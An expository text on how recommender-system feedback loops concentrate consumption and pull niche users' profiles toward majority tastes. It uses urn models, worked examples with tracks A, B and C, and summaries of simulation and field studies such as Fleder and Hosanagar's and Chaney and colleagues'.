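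Fleder and Hosanagar tested boredom in their taste-map simulation by making products less attractive to people who had bought them often and recently. Their basic collaborative filter raised the Gini coefficient by 0.09 when past purchases didn't matter, and still by 0.04 with the strongest boredom they tried. Strong habit also weakened the effect, to 0.02, because people who stick to their old choices follow few recommendations. A second recommender, which ranked products lower if they were popular overall, raised concentration by 0.02 without boredom but lowered it by up to 0.04 with boredom. Bored users skipped the hits it suggested and accepted the less familiar products, which the first recommender rarely offered.

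A service may also count only recent plays. Suppose it ranks Amber and Blue by the last 100 plays, and Blue leads with its usual 65%. At any given moment, the chance that Amber has at least half of those plays is under 0.2%, but it will happen eventually. If the service counts only the last ten plays, the chance is about 25%. Dropping old plays therefore replaces a permanent leader with a series of temporary ones, and each leads for less time when the service counts fewer plays. The current leader still gets more plays than its appeal alone would bring, because the service recommends whichever item is ahead.

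The problem is harder for new items because they start behind. Suppose Amber arrives when Blue already has 1,000 plays. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, Amber wins 67.5% of plays while behind and gains on Blue by 0.35 plays for every play in the group, so it catches up after nearly 2,900 group plays. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, it practically never catches up, even though most listeners prefer it. These figures understate the difficulty because they assume that listeners already know the new track exists. A service can limit the size of a newcomer's deficit by discounting old plays.

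Fleder and Hosanagar suggest that a growing catalogue might spread consumption more than recommenders concentrate it, but neither of their models tests this because both keep the set of products fixed.

### When the recommender changes

Zeng and colleagues asked whether a service could undo the concentration later by changing its recommender. They started from real viewing records, including MovieLens data on 943 users and 1,682 films. In each round of their model, every user dropped the oldest film in their history and added a new one. Old viewings therefore dropped out of the counts, but consumption could still become very concentrated.

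The recommender compared films by their shared viewers and scored the similarity of films a and b as

$$s_{ab}=\frac{\text{number of users who watched both}}{(k_a k_b)^{\theta}},$$

where k is each film's total number of viewers. At θ = 0, only the number of shared viewers matters, which favours hits. At θ = 1, the formula penalises large audiences heavily. Suppose a user has watched a film with 25 viewers. A hit with 500 viewers shares 20 of them, and an obscure film with ten viewers shares eight. The hit wins by 20 to 8 at θ = 0, but the obscure film scores twenty times as high as the hit at θ = 1.

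When users took all their new films from the recommendations, the Gini coefficient for MovieLens rose from 0.67 to 0.88 at θ = 0 and fell to 0.31 at θ = 1. In a sample of Netflix data, it rose from 0.82 to 0.95 at θ = 0 and fell to 0.28 at θ = 1. The researchers then let the system settle under one setting and switched to the other. Switching from θ = 1 to θ = 0 produced as much concentration as using θ = 0 from the start, but the opposite switch reversed only part of the concentration.

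This is *hysteresis*, where an effect partly remains after its cause has gone. It happens here because a film that loses all its viewers has no viewers in common with any other film, so it scores zero for everyone at any θ and does not recover.

Ordinary concentration could be reversed in the model, since the same θ = 1 recommender lowered concentration in the original MovieLens data from 0.67 to 0.31. The lasting damage came after a long period at θ = 0 had caused the least popular films to drop out. It also depended on how users found films without the recommender. If they took every film from its lists, nothing could bring back one that had dropped out. Zeng and colleagues also found hysteresis when users sometimes chose for themselves, but they only tested replacing one recommender with another, not turning recommendations off.

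## Why majority tastes gain the most exposure

In the two-urn model, all listeners had the same tastes. Suppose instead that 60% of a service's listeners prefer track A, 30% prefer B and 10% prefer C. They all play equally often, and each plays their favourite unless they follow a recommendation, which happens with probability r = 0.3. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Listeners keep their own choice 70% of the time and play whatever the service recommends the other 30%. In the long run, A therefore gets at least 42% of plays, B at least 21% and C at least 7%. The table gives the rounded total shares at which the loop settles under different rules for picking the recommendation.

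| What the service recommends | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Any track, in proportion to past plays | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One of the top two, in proportion to past plays | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Any track, in proportion to the square of past plays | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| Always the leading track, if A leads | 72% | 21% | 7% |

The proportional rule leaves the totals unchanged, as it did with Amber and Blue. A gets more exposure than B or C because it has more fans, but the loop doesn't enlarge its lead.

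*The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties* (Bressan, Leucci and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result for products that people can buy repeatedly. Users have their own tastes, and the system recommends products in proportion to their past purchases. Expected shares of purchases then approach the same limits regardless of what happened early on. If everyone buys equally often, follows recommendations equally often and influences everyone else equally, each person's taste has the same weight in the final totals. An early imbalance shrinks in proportion to $t^{r-1}$, where t is the number of purchases and r is the fraction that follow recommendations. Ten times as many purchases reduce the imbalance to about 20% of its size at r = 0.3, but only to about 79% at r = 0.9.

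If the service recommends tracks in proportion to their squared play counts, a 60/30/10 split of plays gives squares of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so A gets 78% of the recommendations with 60% of the plays. The extra recommendations bring A more plays, which raise its share of recommendations again, until A has 68% of the plays and 88% of the recommendations. A short list also favors the most-played tracks. If the service recommends only the top two, C gets no recommendations, even though A and B divide theirs in proportion to their plays.

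With a fixed audience, the majority's lead grows only if the service gives popular items a larger share of recommendations than their share of plays. If it gives them a smaller share, the lead shrinks. For example, if the service recommended tracks in proportion to the square root of past plays, the totals would settle near 55/31/14.

### Over-rewarding in practice

Any short list of top-scoring items can unintentionally give those items more exposure than their scores justify. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, when simulated users follow the recommender, they pick from a ranked list with probability proportional to each item's score. An item that scores just too low to make the list has no chance of being picked through the recommender.

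Personalised systems can also recommend a person's main taste too often. Yeung (2018), in *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, simulated 2,000 users and 100 products divided among ten tastes. The recommender compared products by their shared buyers and always suggested the one with the highest score. When each user had two tastes, the lesser one got less than its share of the recommendations. For example, someone who chose thrillers a fifth of the time would see them in fewer than a fifth of their recommendations. This happened even though users made 95% of their purchases without the recommender.

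Those independent choices limit how far over-rewarding can go. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses markets where every choice depends on earlier ones, which corresponds to r = 1. Suppose all items are equally attractive and an item's chance of being chosen next is proportional to its count raised to some power. If the power is above 1, one item eventually wins every choice. If it is exactly 1, early luck determines each item's long-run share, and if it is between 0 and 1, all shares eventually become equal. In the example with A, B and C, squaring would therefore give one track a monopoly if listeners always followed recommendations, but at r = 0.3 it raises A's share only from 60% to 68%.

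### Unequal influence and changing audiences

The proportional rule can still distort totals if some people's histories count for much more than others'. Bressan and colleagues tested this on six real social networks, including Twitter, Facebook and Yelp, with users getting recommendations from the people they followed and a follow rate of 0.2. The product's overall share stayed within 0.2% of what it would have been without recommendations, even though some users had far more influence than average. They then added an account that everyone followed and that always recommended the same product. This raised the product's share by 5% to 50%, depending on the network and people's initial tastes.

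The audience can also change. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a service with a majority group and a niche group. The service uses one set of weights to guess which group each visitor belongs to, and it keeps adjusting them to reduce its average error. Most visitors come from the majority, so mistakes about that group affect the weights more. Users return more often after a correct guess than after a wrong one, so a group that the service often misclassifies supplies less and less data.

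If the two groups' profiles overlap, niche users start to leave once the majority's share passes a threshold. When the groups are equally active and their average profiles are equally strong, this threshold is 1/(1+s), where s is the similarity of the profiles on the paper's scale. A similarity of 0.5 gives a threshold of 67%. When the profiles point in opposite directions, both groups stay. Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted the model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Niche users left that service disproportionately, as the model predicts, although they may also have had other reasons.

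A's share would rise if listeners left, even if no tracks were over-rewarded. If all of C's fans left, A would have 60 of the remaining 90 listeners, and its share under the proportional rule would rise from 60% to 67%.

### When a less popular item can lead

With the full audience and the rule that always recommends the leader, B keeps its lead if it somehow gets ahead of A, although A has twice as many fans. B then receives its own 21% of plays plus the 30% that follow recommendations, and the totals settle at 42% for A, 51% for B and 7% for C.

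C can't do the same. If C were in front, it would get 7% + 30% = 37% of the plays, while A would still get 42% and eventually overtake it. In general, write $a_A$ for the share of listeners who prefer A and $a_j$ for the share who prefer another item $j$. Item $j$ can keep a lead over A only if

$$(1-r)a_j+r>(1-r)a_A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_A-a_j<\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

At a follow rate of r = 0.3, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.43. B can stay ahead because its following trails A's by 0.30, but C cannot because its following trails A's by 0.50. Only A can keep the lead when the follow rate is below about 23%. Either A or B can keep it between 23% and 33%, and any of the three can above 33%. With only two tracks, the condition reduces to the threshold in the two-urn model.

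Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove a broader result for choices that depend on the current ranking. A ranking can last only if, while it is in place, higher-ranked items gain plays faster than lower-ranked ones. If every item always has some chance of being played, any ranking that meets this condition has some chance of becoming permanent, whatever the initial play counts.

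They apply the theorem to a list of links sorted by clicks. A user notices a link with a probability that depends on its position, then clicks if the link is relevant to them. Suppose tracks A, B and C were links with relevance probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With A second, B could stay first only if users noticed the first position more than twice as often as the second, and C could stay first only if they noticed it more than six times as often.

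Analytis and colleagues describe a link's relevance probability as a measure of its objective quality, and they warn that popularity rankings can put worse links on top. But this probability, like plays per exposure, depends partly on audience size, so the ranking they consider correct favours the majority's tastes.

B can take the lead in the example, but if A and B are tied with C well behind, A takes the permanent lead about 86% of the time. When B leads, consumption is more even than it would be without recommendations. The Gini coefficient for the three tracks is 0.33 without recommendations, 0.43 when A leads and 0.29 when B leads. The leader rule therefore usually favours the majority and adds concentration, though chance can prevent either effect.

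Chance has less effect when past plays are squared than under the leader rule. At r = 0.3, B can't keep a lead under the squaring rule, because a narrow lead brings it only slightly more recommendations than A. The leader rule gives B all the recommendations as soon as it is one play ahead.

The more often users follow recommendations, the more arbitrary the result, because fewer plays reflect what anyone wanted. In one of Yeung's simulations, users had to choose for themselves about 73% of the time before the recommendations reliably matched their tastes. Well below that level, the recommendations fitted users' tastes no better than random ones. The service had plenty of purchase data, but most of it came from people following earlier recommendations.

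### Two camps and an empty middle

We can tell whether the loop favours the most common taste or the average one only when the two differ. Suppose 55 listeners are at 2 on the taste map and 45 are at 9. Their average position is 5.15, where there are no listeners. The service has one track at each of these three positions.

With the leader rule and r = 0.3, the track at 2 settles at 68.5% of plays if it leads, and the track at 9 settles at 31.5%. The average position of what people play moves from 5.15 to about 4.2, toward the larger camp and away from the middle. If the service recommended the middle track to everyone, it would get only 30% of plays and finish behind both of the others. Listeners would have to follow recommendations for it more than about 35% of the time for it to stay in first place.

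The smaller camp has a fair chance here because its following is only 0.10 smaller. If the two camps' tracks start equal and no others compete, the track at 9 takes the permanent lead about 38% of the time. It then gets 61.5% of plays, and the average position rises to 6.3. The loop enlarges the lead of whichever camp gets ahead, which is more likely, but not certain, to be the larger one.

A service that ranks tracks by popularity puts the most-played ones first, so it doesn't necessarily pull people toward average taste. A compromise between different tastes ranks highly only if many people like it or are willing to follow recommendations for it.

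### When the majority splits its plays

The number of tracks in each style also matters. Ranking tracks by plays can split the vote, as in an election with several similar candidates. If a popular style has many tracks, its listeners may spread their plays among them, and each track can rank below one from a less popular style with fewer tracks.

Suppose the 60% who prefer A's style now divide their plays equally among ten similar tracks, so each gets 6%. The 30% who prefer B's style also have ten, which get 3% each. C, the only track of its kind, keeps its 10% and now leads the chart, even though its audience is the smallest of the three.

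If the service waits until C's lead is clear and then recommends the leader to everyone at r = 0.3, C rises to 37% of all plays. The ten tracks in A's style get 42% in total, or 4.2% each. If the service instead recommends tracks in proportion to their squared shares, C settles at about 30%. But if it recommends the leader from the first play, any of the 21 tracks could gain a permanent lead, because none trails C by more than seven percentage points.

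In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) tested how splitting interacts with a popularity ranking. They asked 786 people whether they were cat people, dog people or neither. About 55% were dog people and 30% were cat people. Each person then clicked on one photo from a vertical list of 20 buttons for cat and dog photos. The list had 3, 8, 12 or 17 dog photos, which started at the bottom. For half of the participants the order stayed fixed, and for the rest the list put the most-clicked photos first.

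| Dog photos in the list | Clicks on dog photos, fixed order | Clicks on dog photos, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

With the fixed order, 17 dog photos got more clicks in total than three did. With the popularity order, the three got more than the 17. People who preferred dogs but had only three dog photos to choose from concentrated their clicks on them, so those photos climbed the list. Near the top, the photos also attracted people who had no strong preference.

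Each of the eight conditions was a single sequence of about 100 people, so early luck may explain some of these differences. To check this, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens estimated how strongly participants responded to position and to their own preferences, then used the estimates to simulate each condition 1,000 times. In simulations with the same mix of participants in every condition, three dog photos together averaged 75% of clicks under the popularity order, while 17 together averaged 47%. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

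Most participants preferred dogs, though, so the experiment doesn't show a minority taste beating a majority one. Germano and colleagues covered that case only in simulations, where a group of items still got more clicks when it had fewer members, even if seven times as many users preferred the other group.

Mainstream listening may often be split among many similar tracks, since a large audience gives producers a reason to make more of the same kind of thing. This limits how well a chart of individual tracks reflects majority taste. A single niche track can outrank every mainstream track even when total mainstream listening is six times as large as niche listening.

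### A simulation on the taste map

Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 users with varied tastes and 50 products, all scattered on a map according to the same bell-shaped distribution. Users take turns buying one product or nothing, first for 50 rounds without recommendations and then for 50 with them. Fleder and Hosanagar repeated this on 1,000 random maps for each of their two main recommenders.

If a user knows two products and one is twice as far from their tastes as the other, they are 1,024 times less likely to buy the more distant one. A recommendation makes the user aware of a product and multiplies its appeal by about 148, as much as moving it roughly 40% closer would. Users therefore often accept recommendations for products near their tastes and almost always ignore recommendations for distant ones.

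The basic recommender, which uses the neighbourhood method, raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81. A version that divides each product's score by its total sales raised the average to 0.74 and lowered concentration in 16% of runs, so even a strong discount for popularity usually didn't cancel the effect. The average number of different products each person bought fell from 1.67 to 1.47 with the basic recommender and rose to 1.83 with the version that discounts popularity.

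The researchers also compared these systems with simpler ones, using 30 runs for each:

| Recommendation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Lowest-selling product | 0.45 |
| Median-selling product | 0.61 |
| Favourite of similar users, discounted for total sales | 0.74 |
| Favourite of similar users | 0.81 |
| Best-selling product | 0.81 |
| Five best-selling products | 0.85 |

Recommending the overall best-seller added no more concentration than recommending the favourites of similar users, because one product can't be close to everybody's taste and many users ignored it. The personalised recommender suggested products closer to each user's taste, so users accepted them more often. Showing five best-sellers made it more likely that at least one would appeal.

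The effect of a personalised recommender therefore depends on what it replaces. Replacing a list of five best-sellers with the basic recommender lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.85 to 0.82, but adding the same recommender where people had no guidance raised it.

Recommendations also had to make products more appealing to have much effect on concentration. When they only made users aware of a product, the basic recommender raised concentration very slightly and the discounted one lowered it very slightly.

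### How much of the result is built in

A higher Gini coefficient doesn't show that the best-selling products are near the centre of the map. Central products do have an advantage in the simulation, and much of it comes from an assumption about what users know at the start.

Users and products follow the same distribution, so there are roughly as many users for each product at the edge as at the centre. Distance alone gives central products little advantage in initial sales, because they have more potential buyers nearby but also more competitors. Awareness is much less equal. The chance that a user initially knows a product is

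$$0.75\,e^{-d_0^2/0.35}+0.25\,e^{-d_u^2/0.117},$$

where $d_0$ is the product's distance from the centre and $d_u$ is its distance from the user. Every user has at least a 75% chance of knowing a product at the exact centre, however little it suits them. A user far from the centre has only about a 25% chance of knowing a product that matches their taste perfectly. On average, users start out knowing about six of the 50 products, most of them central.

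Fleder and Hosanagar chose these values to represent a market where mass advertising makes people aware of mainstream products. They report that other values changed the size of the increase in concentration but not its direction, which supports their main claim about concentration. The simulation is weaker evidence that central tastes win because of the feedback loop, since central products have a large head start before the recommender makes its first suggestion.

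If the service recommended the same item to everyone, central products would have some advantage even without that head start. With this distribution of users, the average squared distance to a user is 2 from the centre and 6 from a point two units away. More users are therefore close enough to a central product to accept it, and each acceptance helps it stay at the top of the ranking.

In a 2009 variant of the simulation, a product very close to the centre became a runaway hit. The variant had 48 users and 48 products, and each user made 75 choices that favoured nearby products before the recommender was switched on. In one run, the recommender suggested the product that was most popular among all the other users. The central product got more than 1,500 of the 3,600 choices, while 26 products got fewer than ten each. In the other run, each user got recommendations from one randomly assigned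 partner. No product got more than 10% of the choices, and the Gini coefficient was 0.52, compared with 0.79 in the first run. The two runs were selected as clear examples, so they can't show how often a central product wins.

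## How niche users' consumption moves toward the centre

Mira, a hypothetical listener, is one of the 10% who prefer track C, and on her own she would play nothing else. Like everyone on the service, she follows recommendations 30% of the time, so at least 70% of her plays are C, whatever rule the service uses to choose recommendations.

Suppose Mira chooses 70% of her plays herself, always track C, and takes the other 30% from recommendations. Across the service, tracks A, B and C account for 60%, 30% and 10% of past plays. If the service recommends tracks in proportion to those plays, Mira ends up playing 73% C, 18% A and 9% B. If it always recommends the most-played track, A, she plays 70% C and 30% A.

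Under the proportional rule, Mira's consumption drifts even though concentration doesn't rise. She and the other fans of C play it less, but everyone else now plays it 3% of the time, which exactly makes up for the loss. Someone who checked only the Gini coefficient would miss this drift.

The exchange costs some listeners more of their favourite than others:

| Favourite | Share of listeners | Plays of favourite, proportional rule | Plays of favourite, leader rule |
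|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 73% | 70% |

Under the proportional rule, a listener whose favourite has a share $a$ of all plays ends up playing it less, by a fraction $r(1-a)$. This reduction is larger for rarer tastes, up to a maximum of $r$.

These figures are for users who all follow recommendations equally often, but Mira might well skip most of the hits. If she followed only 10% of her recommendations, about 91% of her plays would still be C. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated users also almost always ignored products far from their tastes.

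### What Mira plays, her profile and what she likes

So far only Mira's plays have moved toward the centre. Her tastes could move too, and so could her *profile*, which is the service's estimate of those tastes. Her profile changes when the service next trains on her listening history, and it can change even if her tastes don't.

Suppose the service now personalises half of its recommendations. That half matches the mix of tracks in Mira's profile, which starts as all C, and the other half still matches the service's totals. At first, 55% of her recommendations are C, because C makes up all of the personalised half and a tenth of the rest. The table shows how much of her listening is C as the service retrains.

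| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendations | 100% | 100% |
| First round | 86.5% | 64% |
| After one retraining | 84.5% | 50% |
| Long run | 84% | 40% |

With r = 0.8, Mira chooses C herself for 20% of her plays and gets it from recommendations for another 44%. The service retrains on this history, so her new profile is 64% C, and the share of C in her next recommendations falls from 55% to 37%. Her plays then move further away from C, and so does the next profile. Retraining adds 24 percentage points to the movement at r = 0.8 but little at r = 0.3, where nearly all of the movement comes in the first round.

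Throughout, Mira plays C every time she chooses for herself. But if a service doesn't separate those plays from recommended ones, its profile of her will eventually show C as a minority interest.

The usual accuracy tests can miss this problem. They hide part of each user's history and check whether the recommender ranks the hidden items highly. In Yeung's simulations, this test gave good scores even when heavy reliance on the recommender had made its suggestions no better than random. The recommender predicted the hidden purchases well because most of them had come from its own suggestions.

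A user's profile can also start out too close to the majority, before any loop begins. When a service has weak evidence about a new user, it will usually do best by assuming a common taste. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a recommender that is meant to give everyone what they like but has only a noisy measurement of each user's type. Suppose 20% of users belong to the minority, and measurements are normally distributed around 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. By Haupt's formula, the service should recommend minority content only when the measurement is below about 0.15. It then gives majority content to 38% of minority users and minority content to fewer than 5% of majority users. Overall, minority content makes up 16% of recommendations, although 20%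 of users want it.

Haupt also states a general theorem that minority content can't exceed the minority's share of users if errors are symmetric between the groups. This seems too strong. Suppose 20% of users belong to the minority and a yes-or-no signal identifies 85% of each group correctly. Of the users it marks as minority, 59% really are, so the service should show minority content to everyone marked, who make up 29% of users. Errors can therefore favour either group. Haupt's own results allow minority content to reach twice the minority's share when the service can identify minority users more accurately than majority ones.

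### Simulated users whose tastes can't change

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) kept users' tastes fixed to isolate the effect on behaviour. They simulated 100 users. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item, never repeating any. Users chose the item with the highest expected value after multiplying each value by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's position in the list. A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if its expected value was more than 6.3 times as high.

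The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list:

- overall popularity
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to the user's profile
- matrix factorisation
- social filtering, which uses what a user's contacts consumed
- random order
- an ideal order based on each user's true values

The researchers paired each user with the one whose profile was most similar and measured the overlap between their histories with the Jaccard index. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair had under ideal recommendations.

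When systems trained only once, after 50 steps, the overlap in what users consumed rose slightly above the ideal level and then came back down. When they retrained at every step from the tenth onward, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept rising under all of them except the random one. Users didn't get correspondingly more value from what they consumed.

Similar users can come to overlap more without drifting toward majority taste. Two jazz fans, for example, could settle on the same jazz records without either playing more pop. Chaney and colleagues therefore also measured overlap between randomly paired users. Popularity ranking raised this overlap the most, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering at about the same level. Content filtering raised it least, but still above the ideal level. These results fit general convergence better than convergence within niches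 alone, although they don't show which tastes users converged on.

Users who lost more value relative to ideal recommendations also tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be users whose tastes don't fit the few dimensions the recommender uses. In that case, the recommender's poor profile of them could cause both the lost value and the extra overlap, so the correlation doesn't show that overlap causes the loss.

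Overlap and concentration also varied separately in the simulation. Matrix factorisation and content filtering increased the overlap in what users consumed by similar amounts, but consumption was spread less evenly across items under matrix factorisation.

More recent simulations start from real histories, and their results vary a lot between data sets. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* retrains its recommenders every month and compares a follow rate of 0 with a follow rate of 1. On Amazon purchases, the average overlap between users more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On listening data from the music site Last.fm, it rose by 15% at most and fell slightly under one recommender. The Last.fm catalogue had many more items per user, which leaves less room for overlap. The results don't separate niche users from the rest.

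### Film profiles of men and women

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* simulated changes in users' profiles, using about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender and gave every user a list of films. The simulation chose films from these lists, with higher-ranked films more likely to be chosen. It then estimated a rating for each chosen film and added it to the user's history. The researchers tested a popularity ranking, a neighbourhood method and a form of matrix factorisation.

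Each user was described by the mix of 18 genres in their history. Under all three recommenders, these mixes moved further from their starting points as the rounds went on.

Men were 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings. The difference between men's and women's genre mixes shrank sharply. Women's combined mix moved toward the original mix of the whole population, while men's moved slightly away from it. Individual women's profiles also changed more than men's. The researchers attribute this to men having rated more films, which made the recommender more likely to suggest films that men had rated.

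The simulated users picked only from the recommended list, and their choices depended on a film's rank, not on whether it suited them, so the shift among real users would probably be smaller. Gender is also a rough stand-in for taste, since a woman who loves the most popular action films counts as part of the minority here.

The men's results suggest that users were not all moving toward the population's average, because the men did not move closer to it. The most recommended films may have had a different genre mix from the average film in people's histories, which would fit the difference between the mode and the average, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. The paper stresses that only the users' profiles in the system changed and that it has no evidence about their underlying tastes.

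Users can also drift out of a niche without all moving toward the same content. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (2024) simulated music recommendations for listeners in different countries. Across combinations of country and recommender, local music became under-represented more often than American music became over-represented. The researchers infer that tracks from various other countries gradually replaced local ones, mainly because the data contained little local music to begin with.

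### What niche users get

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, ran a more direct test on the same MovieLens data by grouping users by what they watched and comparing their recommendations. They split users into three equal groups by the share of popular films in their histories: blockbuster-focused, diverse and niche-focused. They defined popular films as the top 111, which made up under 3% of the catalogue but received just over 20% of all ratings.

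| Recommender | Popular films' share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 100% |
| Neighbourhood method comparing films | 100% |
| Matrix factorisation (Biased-MF) | Over 74% |
| Matrix factorisation (RankALS) | Over 64% |

The 100% figures apply to every group, so a neighbourhood method meant to personalise recommendations gave even the most niche-focused users only the top 111 films. The matrix factorisation figures combine all users. No group, including the blockbuster fans, got a mix that matched its history well, but the mismatch was worst for niche-focused users.

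These figures describe what the recommenders offered in a single round, so the effect on consumption depends on how often users follow the recommendations. Suppose popular films make up 10% of a niche viewer's own choices and 40% of a blockbuster fan's. If both choose 30% of their films from the same list of recommendations, and 64% of the films on that list are popular, the niche viewer's share rises by 16 percentage points to 26%, and the blockbuster fan's rises by seven points to 47%.

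*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) made a similar comparison with two algorithms on three entertainment data sets. Users with the least interest in popular items always got the least accurate predictions, and their recommendations fitted their past consumption worst. On two of the data sets, they also had the largest jump in popularity between what they had consumed and what the system recommended, but on Last.fm the jump was larger for other users. The researchers attributed this to repeat listening, because their measure ignores how often someone played an item. A listener who plays one obscure album a hundred times and ten hits once each would count as a fan of hits by that measure.

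"Niche" in these studies means a liking for items with few users, which isn't quite the same as having tastes far from the most common ones. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) averages the popularity of everything a user has consumed and labels the user niche if that average is below the median, so about half of all users are niche by definition. The paper finds many highly active users among them and comparatively few among mainstream users. This may be partly because keen viewers run out of popular films, as Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out. Someone with ordinary tastes who watches a film every night will eventually have a fairly obscure viewing history.

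Differences like these make the studies hard to compare. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers use "popularity bias" to mean several different things, often without saying which one they are measuring.

Running out of hits may also explain some evidence that seems to contradict the drift. *BiCoRec* (2025) finds that the ratio of popular to niche items falls at later positions in users' histories, and concludes that people come to prefer less popular items over time. But only active users have long histories, so the later positions represent a more active group than the earlier ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that real histories fill up with hits as they grow.

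### A jump at the first recommendation

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ran simulated users on a large recommender in commercial use. Each user started with one random item, then picked at random from ten recommendations at every step. The system updated the user's profile after each choice, but the researchers didn't retrain the underlying model.

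They measured popularity as an item's percentile in the catalogue:

| Starting item | Average start | After one recommendation | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 14th | 80th | 82nd |
| Most popular quarter | 88th | 87th | 84th |

Users who started with an obscure item made almost all of their move toward more popular items in one step. This is closer to Haupt's account, in which a service with little evidence about a user assumes a common taste, than to a slow build-up through retraining. It also isn't clear how mainstream the items they reached were. The catalogue had millions of items, so hundreds of thousands were above the 82nd percentile of popularity, and many of those could still be far from hits.

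Users' choices made some difference. Simulated users with a strong preference for the least popular option on each list settled on items of middling popularity, and their starting item still affected how popular those items were after 20 steps. Yao and colleagues also tested matrix factorisation on MovieLens, starting from real users' histories. The first recommendations were much more popular than the films in those histories, but popularity then declined over 150 steps. The system never recommended the same film twice, so it may simply have run out of popular films.

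Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, ran simulations that started from real Amazon purchase histories and compared light, medium and heavy buyers. Recommendations broadened what medium and heavy buyers bought but had little effect on light buyers. The study grouped people by how much they bought rather than by taste, so each group probably mixes common and unusual tastes.

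The largest recent field experiment, with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, has a similar gap because its main results are averages over all of them. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that improvements to the recommender moved viewing from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of titles hardly gained. Niche viewers could have shared in this shift, missed it or moved the other way. Drift among people with unusual tastes therefore has good support from simulations and from tests of what recommenders offer, but much less from live services.

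### Whether tastes change too

In principle, the service could easily test whether Mira's tastes have changed by no longer recommending anything to her and seeing what she plays. If she goes back to playing only C, the recommender changed her consumption but not her taste. If she keeps choosing A, she has probably come to like it, or has at least formed a habit. The simulations so far can't show whether tastes change, because their users either have fixed tastes or choose without regard to taste.

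Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, built a model in which tastes do respond. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, so it gives each item a score $s$ by combining the user's list of numbers with the item's. A positive score means that it expects the user to like the item more often than not. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

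and the system shows high-scoring items more often.

The model then assumes that the user's real reaction is slightly stronger than the prediction. Users like items with positive scores a little more than the system expects, and items with negative scores a little less. For a positive score, the true probability is

$$\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)\,2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2},$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user's tastes shift. For a negative score, $\sigma(s)$ replaces $1-\sigma(s)$ in the second term. The effect is largest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them.

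Take a listener with γ = 0.5, a score of 0.5 for jazz and a score of −0.5 for pop:

| | Score | Predicted chance of liking | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| Pop | −0.5 | 38% | 21% |

If a user likes jazz more than the system predicted, the system raises her jazz score. If she likes pop less than predicted, it lowers her pop score. The new scores lead to reactions that are again stronger than predicted, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the list of numbers representing the user keeps growing in magnitude and never settles. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign.

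The model therefore predicts movement *away* from the centre for a niche user whose profile starts with positive scores for niche items and negative scores for mainstream ones. A jazz listener with this profile would move further into jazz and come to dislike pop. In one simulation, users initially liked rare items, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. The system recommended these items more and more, however rare they were. The design favoured this result, though, because the rare items had the highest values on every feature that these users liked.

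The same mechanism could move a user toward the centre if her profile already gives mainstream items positive scores. Mira's profile could do this after enough rounds at r = 0.8, when most of her recorded plays are A and B. Under the model's assumptions, she would then start to like A more, which would make her mistaken profile partly accurate. The model doesn't include other users or consumption counts, so it can't show how often profiles come to give mainstream items positive scores.

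The model also can't show that real tastes change, because it assumes they do. With γ = 0, users react exactly as the system predicts, and nothing moves on average. The paper also reports a Facebook experiment with two groups of about 37,000 users each, all of whom had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For three weeks, the company showed one group fewer of these videos, and that group's overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. This suggests that they had been getting more of those videos than they wanted. The experiment measured only what people saw and did, so it doesn't show that earlier recommendations had changed what they liked.

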